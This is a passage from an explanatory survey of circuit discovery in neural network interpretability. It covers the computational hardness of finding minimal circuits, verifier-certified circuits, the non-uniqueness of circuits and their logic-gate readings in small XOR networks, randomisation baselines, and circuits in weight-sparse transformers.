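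### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

Adolfi and colleagues study networks made of plain layers of neurons, and ablate a neuron by setting it to zero. In their basic problem, we are given a network, one input and a number u, and must find a circuit of at most u neurons that produces the network's output on that input. They proved that this problem is NP-complete. We can check a proposed circuit by running it once, but nobody knows an algorithm that always finds one in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows like a fixed power of the network's size rather than exponentially. An algorithm like that would also solve many other problems that nobody knows how to solve in polynomial time. Most experts believe that no such algorithm exists, though nobody has proved it.

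One of those other problems is to find k people in a list of friendships who all know one another. The proof turns it into a search for a circuit. The network has

- one input neuron, which is always active;
- one neuron for each person;
- one neuron for each friendship, which is active only if both friends' neurons are;
- one output neuron, which is active only if at least k(k − 1)/2 friendship neurons are, because that is the number of friendships within a group of k.

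Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat all know one another, Dan knows only Cat, and k is 3. The network has 10 neurons, and any sufficient circuit needs three of the four friendship neurons. If it keeps the three friendships among Ann, Ben and Cat, it needs three person neurons, which makes 8 neurons with the input and output. Any other three friendships involve all four people, so the circuit needs 9. A sufficient circuit of 8 neurons therefore exists exactly when three people all know one another. With thousands of people and a larger k, finding the small circuit is as hard as finding k people who all know one another.

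This network has four layers however many people are on the list, so the problem is hard even for shallow networks. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can even guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within any percentage that the user chooses. The same is true of algorithms that make random choices and occasional errors. Counting the sufficient circuits is also intractable, so we can't work out beforehand whether a random search is likely to find one.

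The problem gets harder if the circuit has to match the network on all possible inputs. Adolfi and colleagues proved that this version is complete for a higher class, Sigma-2. Even checking a proposed circuit is hard. A single disagreement refutes the circuit, but confirming it means ruling out a disagreement on every possible input, and a network with only 30 on/off input values has more than a billion possible inputs. We can efficiently translate the one-input problem into a logic puzzle called SAT, which has good solvers, but we can't do this for the all-inputs problem.

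Adolfi and colleagues think this gap partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a dataset often fail elsewhere. Another, simpler reason is that a search that tests circuits on only one dataset doesn't select for circuits that work on others.

### A quick search for a weaker kind of circuit

A quasi-minimal circuit, which needs only one node whose removal breaks it, is easy to find for a given input. Put the neurons in any order, and consider removing the first one, the first two, and so on. Removing none leaves the behaviour intact and removing all of them destroys it, so at some point one more removal must break it. Binary search finds such a point by testing the middle of the range and then keeping the half that has an intact end and a broken end. With eight neurons it might go like this:

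| Neurons removed | Behaviour | Where a break must lie |
|---|---|---|
| First 4 | Intact | Between 4 and 8 removals |
| First 6 | Broken | Between 4 and 6 |
| First 5 | Intact | Between 5 and 6 |

The circuit is neurons 6, 7 and 8. Removing neuron 6 breaks it, but the search never tested removing 7 or 8 alone, so either could be unnecessary. The search takes three tests for eight neurons and only 20 for a million. The order in which it removes neurons also matters, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest using weights or gradients to help choose an order that gives smaller circuits.

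They argue that ACDC, which removes edges greedily, solves this easier problem. It runs in polynomial time, so we shouldn't expect it to solve the hard ones. They think this is why its circuits can contain unnecessary parts, fail on new inputs and change with the settings.

Hadad and colleagues proved that the guarantee of a greedy search depends on how many passes it makes over the nodes. A single pass is certain only to visit a quasi-minimal circuit at some point, because a node it keeps early may become removable later. Repeating the pass until no node can be removed gives a locally minimal circuit, but in the worst case the number of tests then grows with the square of the number of nodes. For the roughly 32,000 edges of GPT-2 small, that would be about 500 million tests. Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether a fast algorithm can always find a subset-minimal circuit when the circuit's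 size doesn't matter.

### Comparing circuit and network over a whole region

A neural network verifier is a program that takes a network, a region of inputs and a description of forbidden outputs, and tries to prove that no input in the region leads to a forbidden output. If it fails, it either returns a counterexample or runs out of time. Hadad and colleagues (ICLR 2026) were the first to use verifiers to find circuits. They used α,β-CROWN, which won that year's verifier competition (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

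Verifiers of this kind calculate bounds layer by layer. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, one neuron computes max(0, x), another computes max(0, −x), and the output is their sum. Each neuron lies between 0 and 1, so the output can't exceed 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two neurons are never active together. A bound of 2 is too loose to prove that the output stays below 1.5, so the verifier splits the region at x = 0. In each half, one of the neurons is always 0, which lowers the bound to 1 and completes the proof. α,β-CROWN calculates tighter bounds but splits cases in the same way. The number of cases can grow exponentially, so Hadad and colleagues had to limit the time for each query, usually to 45 seconds.

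A verifier normally examines one network, whereas sufficiency compares two. Hadad and colleagues therefore build a "siamese" network that contains the full network and a copy of the circuit side by side. Both receive the same image, and the nodes outside the circuit are set to zero in the copy. The combined network outputs the logits of both halves. The circuit passes if

|f_C(z) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every image z in the region,

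where f_C and f_G are the logits that the circuit and the network give to the correct class. The region contains every image whose pixels all lie within a distance ε of those in one of the given images.

Both halves must receive the same image. If each logit ranges from 0 to 10 over the region, separate bounds would allow a gap of 10, even if the two logits always rise and fall together. Ladner and colleagues describe a new standard format for verification problems that can refer to several networks at once, which may make comparisons like this one easier to set up.

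The search is greedy. It starts with the whole network, works from the last layer to the first, and removes a node only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit still passes.

### What certification costs

Hadad and colleagues tested this on four networks. Three classify handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), and the fourth, TaxiNet, turns runway images into a control value for a taxiing aircraft. They searched for about 100 circuits per network, each for a group of three images that the network handled well. In the classifiers, all three images came from the same class. For comparison, they ran the same greedy search but tested each removal only on the three images. They then used the verifier to check whether these "sampled" circuits also met the requirement over the whole region.

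| Network | Removable units | Sampled circuits: size | Sampled circuits that held up | Certified circuits: size | Time, sampled | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 0.3 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 0.1 s | 991 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 0.2 s | 2,971 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s |

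(The paper also gives the MNIST network as 31 neurons, but its layers of 13, 11 and 10 add up to 34.)

All certified circuits held up, which was guaranteed because the search makes only removals it can prove safe. The experiment also shows how often sampled circuits fail and how few extra neurons certified circuits need. On MNIST, certification took about 2,000 times as long but added only about three neurons. The two kinds of circuit overlap heavily. On average, a certified circuit had 4.1 neurons that the sampled one lacked and was missing only 0.8 that the sampled one had.

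A sampled circuit fails if even one image in the region pushes the gap above δ, and such an image may be very rare, so the low percentages don't mean that sampled circuits are wrong about most nearby images. Still, the changes that break them are tiny. Hadad and colleagues show a picture of a bird that looks almost the same before and after the change that breaks its sampled circuit. The certified circuit for that picture keeps an extra filter in the first layer, the only one in that layer that responds strongly and positively in the area where most of the change occurred. This suggests what the filter is for, although the evidence comes from only one picture.

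Certified circuits get larger as the region widens. On MNIST they averaged 14.5 neurons for ε = 0.005, 15.8 for the 0.01 used in the table, and 28.8 for 0.05, which is most of the network. None of the sampled circuits held across the region at 0.05. On TaxiNet, certified circuits already needed an average of 7.9 of the 8 filters at 0.01. Guaranteeing a circuit over a wide region can therefore mean keeping almost the whole network.

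The results also depend on how the match between circuit and network is measured. The MNIST experiment allowed the correct logit to shift by δ = 2, enough to change the odds of the correct class against another by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4. It placed no limit on the other logits, so a certified circuit could choose a different class from the network. When Hadad and colleagues instead required the correct class to stay ahead of the runner-up by at least half the original margin, 73 per cent of the sampled circuits held up. These averaged 5.2 neurons, compared with 12.0 for the certified ones. When they required every logit to stay within 4 of the network's, only 6 per cent of the sampled circuits held up, and the certified ones grew to 28.1 neurons. Sampled circuits are fragile under all three measures, but the 19.2 per cent figure applies only to the first.

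### Patching in values from every nearby image

In those experiments the nodes outside the circuit were always set to zero. Hadad and colleagues also certified circuits against a range of replacement values. The circuit runs on the original image x, while each node outside it takes the value it would have on another image z. The circuit passes if its logit stays within δ of the network's for every z in the region. This is resample ablation with infinitely many samples. To encode this check, they run the full network on z and feed the values of the outside nodes into the circuit's copy.

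They compared the result with greedy searches that used ordinary zero or mean ablation. The percentages show how many of those circuits passed the stricter test:

| Network | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Certified: size | Certified: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20.0 (58.0%) | 19.2 (55.7%) | 17.0 | 715 s |
| GTSRB | 32.6 (38.0%) | 33.4 (40.5%) | 34.3 | 2,907 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 65.1 (46.4%) | 64.1 (33.3%) | 65.6 | 5,409 s |
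| TaxiNet | 5.8 (57.1%) | 5.4 (63.3%) | 5.4 | 176 s |

The percentages leave out circuits for which the verifier ran out of time. These made up at most 5 per cent of circuits in the earlier comparison, but here they made up 12 per cent on MNIST and 31 per cent on CIFAR-10.

On MNIST the certified circuits are smaller than the others, even though their test is stricter, because a nearby image gives the nodes outside the circuit almost the same values as the original image, while zero can be far from those values. This similarity is also a weakness of the test, since the "ablated" nodes still carry most of the information about the image. If the region shrank to the original image alone, every node would keep its original value, and a circuit with no nodes would pass. Halving ε on MNIST from 0.01 to 0.005 reduced the certified circuits from 17.0 neurons to 11.3. In a later experiment, the search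 once removed every node and the empty circuit still passed, a case Hadad and colleagues excluded. Their patching certificates rule out sensitivity to small changes outside the circuit, but they don't show that the circuit would be sufficient if the other nodes carried no information about the image.

### When one greedy pass is enough

A proof that a circuit is sufficient doesn't show that it is minimal. To show minimality, Hadad and colleagues rely on monotonicity, which Tsui and colleagues also assumed. A test is monotonic if adding nodes to a circuit that passes never makes it fail. Ordinary sufficiency isn't monotonic, as the XOR network showed.

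If the test is monotonic, a single greedy pass gives a subset-minimal circuit, meaning one that contains no smaller sufficient circuit. Suppose the pass returns C, but a smaller circuit C′ inside C is also sufficient. Then some node c is in C but not in C′. When the search tested c, the other remaining nodes included all of C′, so by monotonicity they were sufficient. The search would therefore have removed c, which contradicts c being in C.

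Hadad and colleagues prove that a test is monotonic if it combines both kinds of robustness and meets two conditions. The images that supply the replacement values must include all the images on which the circuit runs. The network's activations must also be "closed under concatenation", meaning that if one image in the region gives some nodes certain values and another image gives other nodes certain values, a single image in the region gives all of those values.

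We can see why the second condition matters in a network with two nodes, a = x and b = x, and output a − b, where x lies between 0 and 1. The network always outputs 0. The empty circuit passes because a and b both take their values from the same replacement input and cancel. If we add a to the circuit, a follows the actual input while b still follows the replacement. When the actual input is 1 and the replacement is 0, the output is 1, so the larger circuit fails. The test of the empty circuit never covered a = 1, b = 0, because no single input produces that combination.

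This condition is very restrictive. In a layered network, the values in the first layer determine those in the second, so we can't combine the first layer's values on one image with the second layer's values on another unless the second layer has the same values on every image in the region. All four networks have several layers that respond to the image, so the theorem doesn't guarantee subset-minimality for any of them. It wouldn't cover the circuits in the two tables anyway, because each had to pass only one kind of robustness test. Their certificates of sufficiency are still valid because they don't depend on monotonicity. But some of these circuits may contain smaller sufficient ones, especially where the verifier ran out of time and the search had to keep a node it could have removed.

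### Blocking sets and hitting sets

A subset-minimal circuit is not always the smallest, as the example of ACDC's removal order showed. To find the smallest circuit, Hadad and colleagues look for blocking sets, which are sets of nodes whose removal breaks the behaviour.

Suppose a network can produce its answer through either of two chains, one with the nodes a and b and the other with c, d and e. A blocking set has to cut both chains, so the smallest ones are

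{a, c}, {a, d}, {a, e}, {b, c}, {b, d} and {b, e}.

A hitting set contains at least one node from every blocking set. No single node appears in all six pairs, but {a, b} and {c, d, e} are both hitting sets. The smallest hitting set is {a, b}, which is also the smallest sufficient circuit.

If the test is monotonic, this always works. A sufficient circuit must include at least one node from every blocking set. If it included none from some blocking set, it would lie within the nodes left after removing that set, so those nodes would also be sufficient and the set would not be blocking. Conversely, a set of nodes that includes at least one from every blocking set must be sufficient, because otherwise the nodes outside it would form a blocking set.

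*Trust a Few* (2026), a paper on the assumptions behind protocols, traces the idea to Reiter's theory of diagnosis, in which the minimal explanations of a fault are the minimal hitting sets of certain conflicts. Engineers use the same relation to analyse how a system can fail. Their "cut sets", whose joint failure brings the system down, correspond to blocking sets, and their "path sets", which keep it running, correspond to circuits.

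The algorithm tests sets of one node, then two, then three, and calculates the smallest hitting set after each round. In the example, none of the five single nodes blocks the behaviour, but six of the ten pairs do. After the second round, the algorithm proposes {a, b}, and the verifier confirms that it is sufficient. If the verifier had rejected it, we would still know that no sufficient circuit has fewer than two nodes, because every sufficient circuit has to include a node from each blocking set found so far.

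Hadad and colleagues tried this on 50 MNIST images, using both kinds of robustness at once. With 34 neurons there are 6,579 sets of up to three, so each image can need thousands of queries, though these can run in parallel. Some of the proposed hitting sets passed the test, and some greedy circuits matched the lower bound in size. No greedy circuit was smaller than the bound, which is mild evidence that the test behaved monotonically in practice, since the bound could fail if it didn't. Binary search was the fastest method but produced larger circuits.

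### How far the proofs reach

Finding a smallest hitting set is NP-complete, but modern solvers often manage it. The hardness results of Adolfi and colleagues also concern the worst case, and finding circuits may be much harder in networks that encode puzzles about friendships than in networks trained on digits. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a structure that makes circuits easier to find, but they think the evidence so far is against it. Many spare paths, for example, would make a sufficient circuit easier to find, but they would also leave us with many competing explanations.

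For input features, a suitable network structure removes the difficulty. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) considers networks that process each input feature separately and add up the results. It looks for the smallest set of features that guarantees the prediction when the others may vary within a region. Suppose the score is 5 above the threshold, and letting each of four features vary could lower it by at most 1, 2, 3 and 4. The first two can vary safely, because together they lower the score by at most 3, but letting any third feature vary as well could lower it by 6 or more and change the prediction. The last two features therefore guarantee the prediction, and no smaller set does. After a preparatory step that ranks the features, the number of verifier queries grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. This works because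 features don't interact in these networks, whereas the nodes of an ordinary network do.

Hadad and colleagues used tiny networks, with between 8 and 72 removable units. In the three networks with filters, the search could not remove anything from the later fully connected layers, which contain most of the weights. Each circuit also explains the network's behaviour on only three images and their near neighbours, so it gives little insight into how the network recognises a digit in general. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that such methods currently work only on small models because they are hard to scale to modern transformers.

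Other researchers have obtained guarantees for larger or more modern networks by proving different properties. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify that statements about attention in transformers, such as which words receive the most, hold for all small changes to an input. These guarantees don't show that a circuit is sufficient. *Certified Circuits* (2026) repeats an existing search on random subsets of the examples to obtain a circuit that provably stays the same if someone adds or removes a limited number of examples. It reports an average Jaccard index of 0.973 between circuits from different random seeds on 100 classes of the image collection ImageNet. These circuits are far more stable than those from the automatic searches on language models described earlier, but they can still be wrong about the network.

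*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) comes closest to certifying a circuit in a language model. The task was to close a quotation with the right mark, single or double. Somani trained a model the size of GPT-2 small with components that are easier to verify, removed its normalisation layers, replaced attention heads with short symbolic programs, and adjusted only the parameters attached to those programs. The resulting circuit has three edges and gives the right answer on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. Removing any one edge breaks it, so it is locally minimal on that list. Small changes to its final internal values provably don't affect the answer.

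The proof applies to the rebuilt model, not the original trained one. Somani turned to rebuilding after circuits found by ordinary search repeatedly came close to exact agreement but failed on prompts outside the data used to find them. On a nearly identical task, choosing between a square and a curly closing bracket, the only circuit that matched exactly kept all 144 attention heads.

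## An XOR network with 85 perfect circuits

Proving that one circuit is sufficient doesn't rule out a second, quite different circuit that is also provably sufficient. To see how many there can be, Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to test every circuit. Their main example learned to compute XOR and has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. Unlike the constructed six-node example, it wasn't designed to contain rival circuits, because its weights came from training.

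The network has 18 connections, so there are 262,144 ways to keep or cut them. Méloux and colleagues ran each possible circuit as a standalone network, with every other node and edge removed, and called it perfect if it made no errors, meaning its output always fell on the correct side of 0.5. They found 85 perfect circuits, though the raw outputs of these circuits can still be quite different from the full network's.

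### Reading a circuit as logic gates

A circuit shows which neurons matter but not what they compute, so Méloux and colleagues tried to read each circuit as a set of logic gates. Working from the inputs to the output, they chose a cut-off for each neuron and counted activations above it as 1 and those below it as 0. They then looked for a gate that always gives the neuron's value from the values of the neurons feeding into it. A reading is consistent if every neuron has such a gate. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent readings in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

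A second network of the same size, with 59 perfect circuits, shows how such numbers arise. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one of its circuits, which has four hidden neurons. One neuron in the first layer is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one is 1, and least active when both are 1. With a cut-off of −0.003, this neuron is a NAND gate, which gives 0 only if both inputs are 1. With a cut-off of 0.321, it is a NOR gate, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 0. Both readings fit the activations perfectly, so the test gives no reason to prefer either cut-off.

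Some of the 24 readings differ much less than this. If we read the two first-layer neurons as NAND and NOR, one neuron in the second layer could be an OR of the two or a copy of the NAND. These descriptions differ only when NAND is 0 and NOR is 1, which no input can cause. If we merge all readings that give every neuron the same value on each of the four inputs, only 6 remain. Those six do differ on what the neurons represent, but the raw counts exaggerate the number of different explanations.

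### Starting from an algorithm

We can also work in the other direction, by proposing an algorithm and looking for it in the network. One way to compute XOR is

(A OR B) AND (A NAND B).

Suppose we think that a certain neuron holds the value of "A OR B". An interchange intervention tests this by moving the neuron's activation from one run of the network to another:

1. Run the network on a source input, say (0, 1), and record the neuron's activation. "A OR B" is 1 here.
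2. Run it on a base input, say (0, 0), but set the neuron to the recorded activation.
3. Make the same change in the algorithm. On (0, 0), "A NAND B" is 1, so once we set "A OR B" to 1, the output changes from 0 to 1.

The network passes if its output also changes to 1. If the neuron held "A AND NOT B" instead, as it might in a different algorithm for XOR, its value would be 0 on both inputs and the output should stay at 0. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree. Four possible inputs give 16 pairs to check for each variable.

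An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if its variables respond to interventions in the same way as the matching parts of the network. The full theory also requires the algorithm to account for every part of the network, unless there is a causal reason to leave a part out. Méloux and colleagues point out that the accuracy score doesn't measure whether this requirement is met.

They tested two algorithms on the network with 85 perfect circuits and found 159 alignments that scored 100 per cent, with some for each algorithm. In the second network they tried all 56 suitable formulas for XOR, and four of them aligned perfectly. The formula above was one of these, and "A OR B" could be in either of two neurons, so even a single algorithm had no unique location. Another of the four was

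NOT ((A AND B) OR (A NOR B)),

which is the first formula rewritten. It aligned with the same neurons, with the meanings of 0 and 1 swapped, so these two hardly count as rival algorithms.

### Wider networks, more tasks and handwritten digits

Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on many networks with different random seeds. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. The counts of circuit readings are lower bounds, because the search skipped circuits that kept more than about 70 per cent of the network. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one alignment.

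Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, presumably because they had less spare capacity. The counts fell as the number of gates rose to four, but did not change significantly from four to six. Training with noisy inputs lowered the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but each circuit had so many more readings that the total number of readings rose from 107,000 to 285,000. Training the networks to a lower error didn't solve the problem either.

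To test more realistic data, Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It was too big to search completely, so they searched only its last few layers and found 3,209 perfect circuits. If the earlier layers contain at least one suitable circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. The part they searched has only three inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output, so although the problem also occurs with real images, the result doesn't show that it occurs in a large network.

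### Sufficient but not minimal

The 85 circuits had to be sufficient, but they didn't have to be minimal. A perfect circuit can stay perfect when we add a connection that makes no difference, so a single minimal circuit with six such connections to add would give 2⁶ = 64 perfect circuits. The 85 could therefore come from many unrelated minimal circuits or from only a few.

Méloux and colleagues don't report how many of the 85 circuits are minimal in any sense, but they say that sparsity could not single out one explanation in their experiments. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a later paper from the same group, says that many incompatible circuits remain after selecting for both faithfulness and minimality, without giving a number.

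The simplest way to choose between circuits is to take the sparsest, which sometimes works but fails when there is a tie. *The Dead Salmons* gives an example with two minimal explanations, where a symmetry of the model turns one into the other, so no rule that respects the symmetry can choose between them. Even without a tie, Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. A small circuit can also have many readings. The one with 24 was among the 12 sparsest circuits in its network.

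### Telling circuits apart by outputs and interventions

Méloux and colleagues borrow the word "identifiable" from statistics for a problem whose evidence allows only one answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives two reasons why explanations of networks can fail to be identifiable. *Underspecification* means the evidence is too weak to rule out wrong explanations. We can reduce it by allowing fewer kinds of explanation, for example only minimal ones. *Overdetermination* means the network really has several mechanisms that would each be enough, like GPT-2's name movers and their backups. We can address it with more targeted interventions.

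In 2026, researchers tested how well such remedies work on their own small XOR networks. They first compared only the outputs. The two best circuits both stayed close to the full network on slightly noisy inputs and on inputs far outside the normal range, such as (0, 10), so these tests could not distinguish them. In a network trained with almost no noise, the two tests ranked the circuits differently, with one circuit doing better on noisy inputs and another on distant ones.

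The researchers then changed values inside the first network. When they gave the neurons shared by a circuit and the network values within their normal range, one of the two best circuits followed the network slightly more closely than the other. More extreme values pushed the neurons to the flat ends of their response curves, where nearly all the circuits looked alike. For every circuit they tested, setting neurons *outside* it to extreme values changed the network's behaviour, which should not happen if the circuit were a full explanation.

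The clearest result came from treating a whole circuit as one component and swapping its values between two inputs. Several circuits were perfectly sufficient and necessary by this test. The circuit that had scored slightly better earlier also scored best on two further measures, which check whether the rest of the network can produce the answer without the circuit and whether disturbing the rest spoils the answer. But this circuit was a set of neurons, and several ways of connecting them had identical scores, so interventions could identify the neurons in this network but not the connections.

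### Looking for the whole family

Tsui and colleagues use the example of a server to explain why their search looks for every minimal circuit. The server goes down if its power supply fails, if both of its mirrored disks fail, or if one disk and the processor fail. Someone who knows only the smallest cause, the power supply, won't think to check the disks.

They searched 476 components of Qwen3-1.7B, all attention heads or MLPs, for circuits that answer exam questions in ten subjects. To test a circuit, they used resample ablation, replacing the activations of the components outside it with values from other questions. The circuit passed if its KL divergence from the full model was less than 20 per cent of the divergence with every component ablated. On average, they found 8.9 locally minimal circuits per subject.

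These circuits had little in common. In the three subjects the paper shows in detail, the families had 14, 10 and 8 circuits. Only 7 of the 189 components used in the first family appeared in all of its circuits, compared with 15 of 230 in the second and 10 of 136 in the third. One circuit alone would give a misleading idea of which components the model needs.

The search may have missed some circuits, since even on logic formulas it missed about a third of the minimal sets. Because the circuits are only locally minimal, some may contain smaller sufficient ones. The method assumes monotonicity, but when Tsui and colleagues added random components to circuits in this model, 83 per cent of the enlarged circuits failed the test.

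The circuits also did much worse on new questions. Their divergence was more than half of that with every component ablated, whereas the search had required it to be below 20 per cent. The circuit that ACDC found for each subject did only slightly better. These families of circuits therefore suffice for particular sets of questions, and part of their variety may come from overfitting to those questions.

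### Different circuits, same computation

Two circuits with different edges can be compatible explanations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this with a copying task, in which a model is given a sequence such as A B C D, later is given A B C again, and has to continue with D. The researchers divided the vocabulary into four bands by frequency, from rare to common, and added a mixed set as a control. They ran ACDC three times on each of the five sets in each of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), which produced 75 circuits.

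The circuits differed from band to band, and those for rare words were larger, but these differences don't show that the models copy rare and common words in different ways. Edges that ACDC found for only one band also improved performance on the others, and a core of edges shared by most bands achieved at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions between bands also worked, so the internal values for rare words could replace those for common words. Even repeated runs on the same band gave different circuits that did the same job.

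This is probably because small differences in the data decide which of several interchangeable edges the greedy search keeps. Researchers can see this only if they test the exact edges in a circuit. Many studies instead keep all outgoing edges of every node in the circuit, which can make an incomplete circuit look far more accurate than it is and hides the differences between circuits.

The repeated runs of Edge Pruning already showed that non-uniqueness isn't limited to toy networks, but these results make it less worrying. If all the circuits carry out the same computation, we can understand the mechanism even if we are unsure of the edges. But copying is an unusually simple task, and the five models belong to one family.

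In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to compare mechanisms without describing them. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Since nobody can list all such models, they generate a sample by changing components outside a model's circuit, and they assume that each changed version still works the same way.

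To compare two models, they check whether each version of a model is closer to another version of the same model than to a version of the other model. "Closer" means that a linear transformation can more accurately turn the internal values of one into those of the other. If the two models share an interpretation, the comparison should be like a coin toss. The score is

1 − |s/n − 1|,

where n is the number of rounds, each with one comparison per model, and s counts how often a version is at least as close to its own kind. In 10 rounds there are 20 comparisons. If 10 of them favour the model's own kind, the score is 1, and if 18 do, it is 0.2.

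Sun and Toneva first tested this on cases where they knew the answer. They designed six methods for a transformer to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four that sort the list and two that count its entries, and generated 100 versions of each. Versions of the same method had high scores. Pairs of different sorting methods averaged 0.43, while pairs of a sorting method and a counting method averaged 0.01. The score therefore reflects degrees of similarity as well as exact matches.

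They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the indirect-object task, for which earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, although two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models. If a small model works in the same way as a large one, researchers could study the small one instead. But they need to know which components lie outside the circuit before they can generate new versions, so a mistake about the circuit can carry over into the comparison. The method also doesn't identify the shared interpretation.

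### Accepting several explanations

Perhaps we don't need a single explanation. Classical mechanics has two standard formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which start from different basic quantities but make identical predictions. Physicists use whichever is more convenient. Méloux and colleagues consider a similar view of networks, in which an explanation is good enough if it lets us predict and control what the network does.

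The comparison with physics is only partly convincing. The two formulations agree on every prediction, whereas rival circuits are only known to agree on the inputs and interventions that someone has tested. To control the behaviour, we also need to know the whole family of sufficient circuits, because if we disable only one, another can still produce it.

*The Dead Salmons* also takes a practical view, but argues that researchers should state which questions an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they allowed, and how they measured errors. If several explanations do equally well, researchers should report all of them instead of picking one. Testing on fewer questions can't make an explanation unique, because removing a question never rules out an explanation that answers the remaining ones perfectly.

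### Explanations of untrained networks

The paper takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons* argues that interpretability has the same kind of problem, since several of its methods find plausible explanations in networks with random weights.

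Méloux and colleagues found this in their own experiments, where untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate also had more than one explanation. Such a network does compute the gate, so something inside it must be responsible, and this isn't clearly a false discovery. *The Dead Salmons* cites a more serious problem from 2025, in which causal abstraction methods produced explanations for random networks in general. If the translation between activations and variables is flexible enough, it can do much of the computing itself, and the accuracy will be high even if the network doesn't implement the algorithm.

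As a safeguard, *The Dead Salmons* recommends applying the same method to randomised copies of the network. If b of B copies score at least as well as the real network, the p-value is

(1 + b)/(B + 1).

With 20 copies, the real network has to beat all of them to get below 0.05, since 1/21 ≈ 0.048.

The paper demonstrates this on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's internal values. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, did significantly better than those on the randomised copies only in the middle layers. The same test could apply to circuits, with faithfulness as the score. To pass, a circuit from a trained model would have to be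 more faithful than the circuits that the same search finds in randomised copies.

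## Networks trained to have small circuits

The searches described so far take a trained network as it is, but training can also make the circuits smaller. Researchers at OpenAI did this with language models by forbidding most connections. Another group did it by penalising large weights in a graph network trained on a task with a known algorithm.

### Holding most weights at zero

In an ordinary, "dense" transformer, almost every weight is non-zero, so each neuron connects to thousands of others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while keeping most weights at exactly zero. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number kept during the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about 1 weight in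 1,000 was non-zero.

They then looked for circuits on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens (words or pieces of text). A node in these circuits is a single neuron or a number that a layer reads, writes or uses for attention. An edge is a single non-zero weight. These units are much smaller than the attention heads in the GPT-2 circuits.

The search learns a mask for each node, much like the mask learning used on the greater-than task, and minimises

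task loss + λ × (number of nodes kept).

The task loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability of the right token. Gao and colleagues usually pruned to a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to p ≈ 0.86. They froze each removed node at its average over the general training text, which removes more information than an average over the task's own prompts would. For example, in one task the model must tell whether a variable holds a set or a string. If the replacement values came from a prompt with the same variable name, pruning could remove the part of the circuit that copies the name.

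At equal loss on general text, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than the dense model's. This figure counts edges, which favours sparse models. If 30 nodes feed into 30 others, a dense model has 900 edges between them, while a model that keeps 1 weight in 100 has about 9. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, counted nodes instead. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, but on the third the advantage was smaller and one sparse model had none. Sparse training therefore seems to shrink circuits, though probably by less than the factor of 16 suggests.

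### Closing a string with the right quotation mark

A Python string that opens with a single quotation mark must close with one, and the same goes for double marks. Gao and colleagues found a circuit for this with 12 nodes and 9 edges, which works as follows:

1. The opening mark writes to a few channels, which are entries in the list of numbers the model keeps for each token.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP read those channels. One, the detector, is positive for either kind of mark. The other, the classifier, is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
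3. A later attention head uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. Its query at the last token is always the same positive number, so it attends to wherever the detector is active.
4. The head copies the classifier's value to the last token. A positive value favours a double closing mark and a negative value a single one.

Suppose there are ten tokens, the query is 5, and the detector is 1 at the opening mark and 0 elsewhere. The head's attention to the mark is e⁵/(e⁵ + 9) ≈ 0.94. If the classifier is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head writes about +0.94 or −0.94 at the last token, which settles the answer. (These numbers are invented.)

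The circuit is sufficient, because it still does the task almost perfectly when everything else is mean-ablated. It is also necessary, because deleting its few edges from the whole network makes the model fail, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). No backup takes over, unlike in GPT-2 small when the name movers are missing.

Gao and colleagues also tested parts of the explanation separately. To check whether the query is constant, they replaced it with a fixed number across all the general text. This raised the loss by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero, so the query is approximately constant even outside the task.

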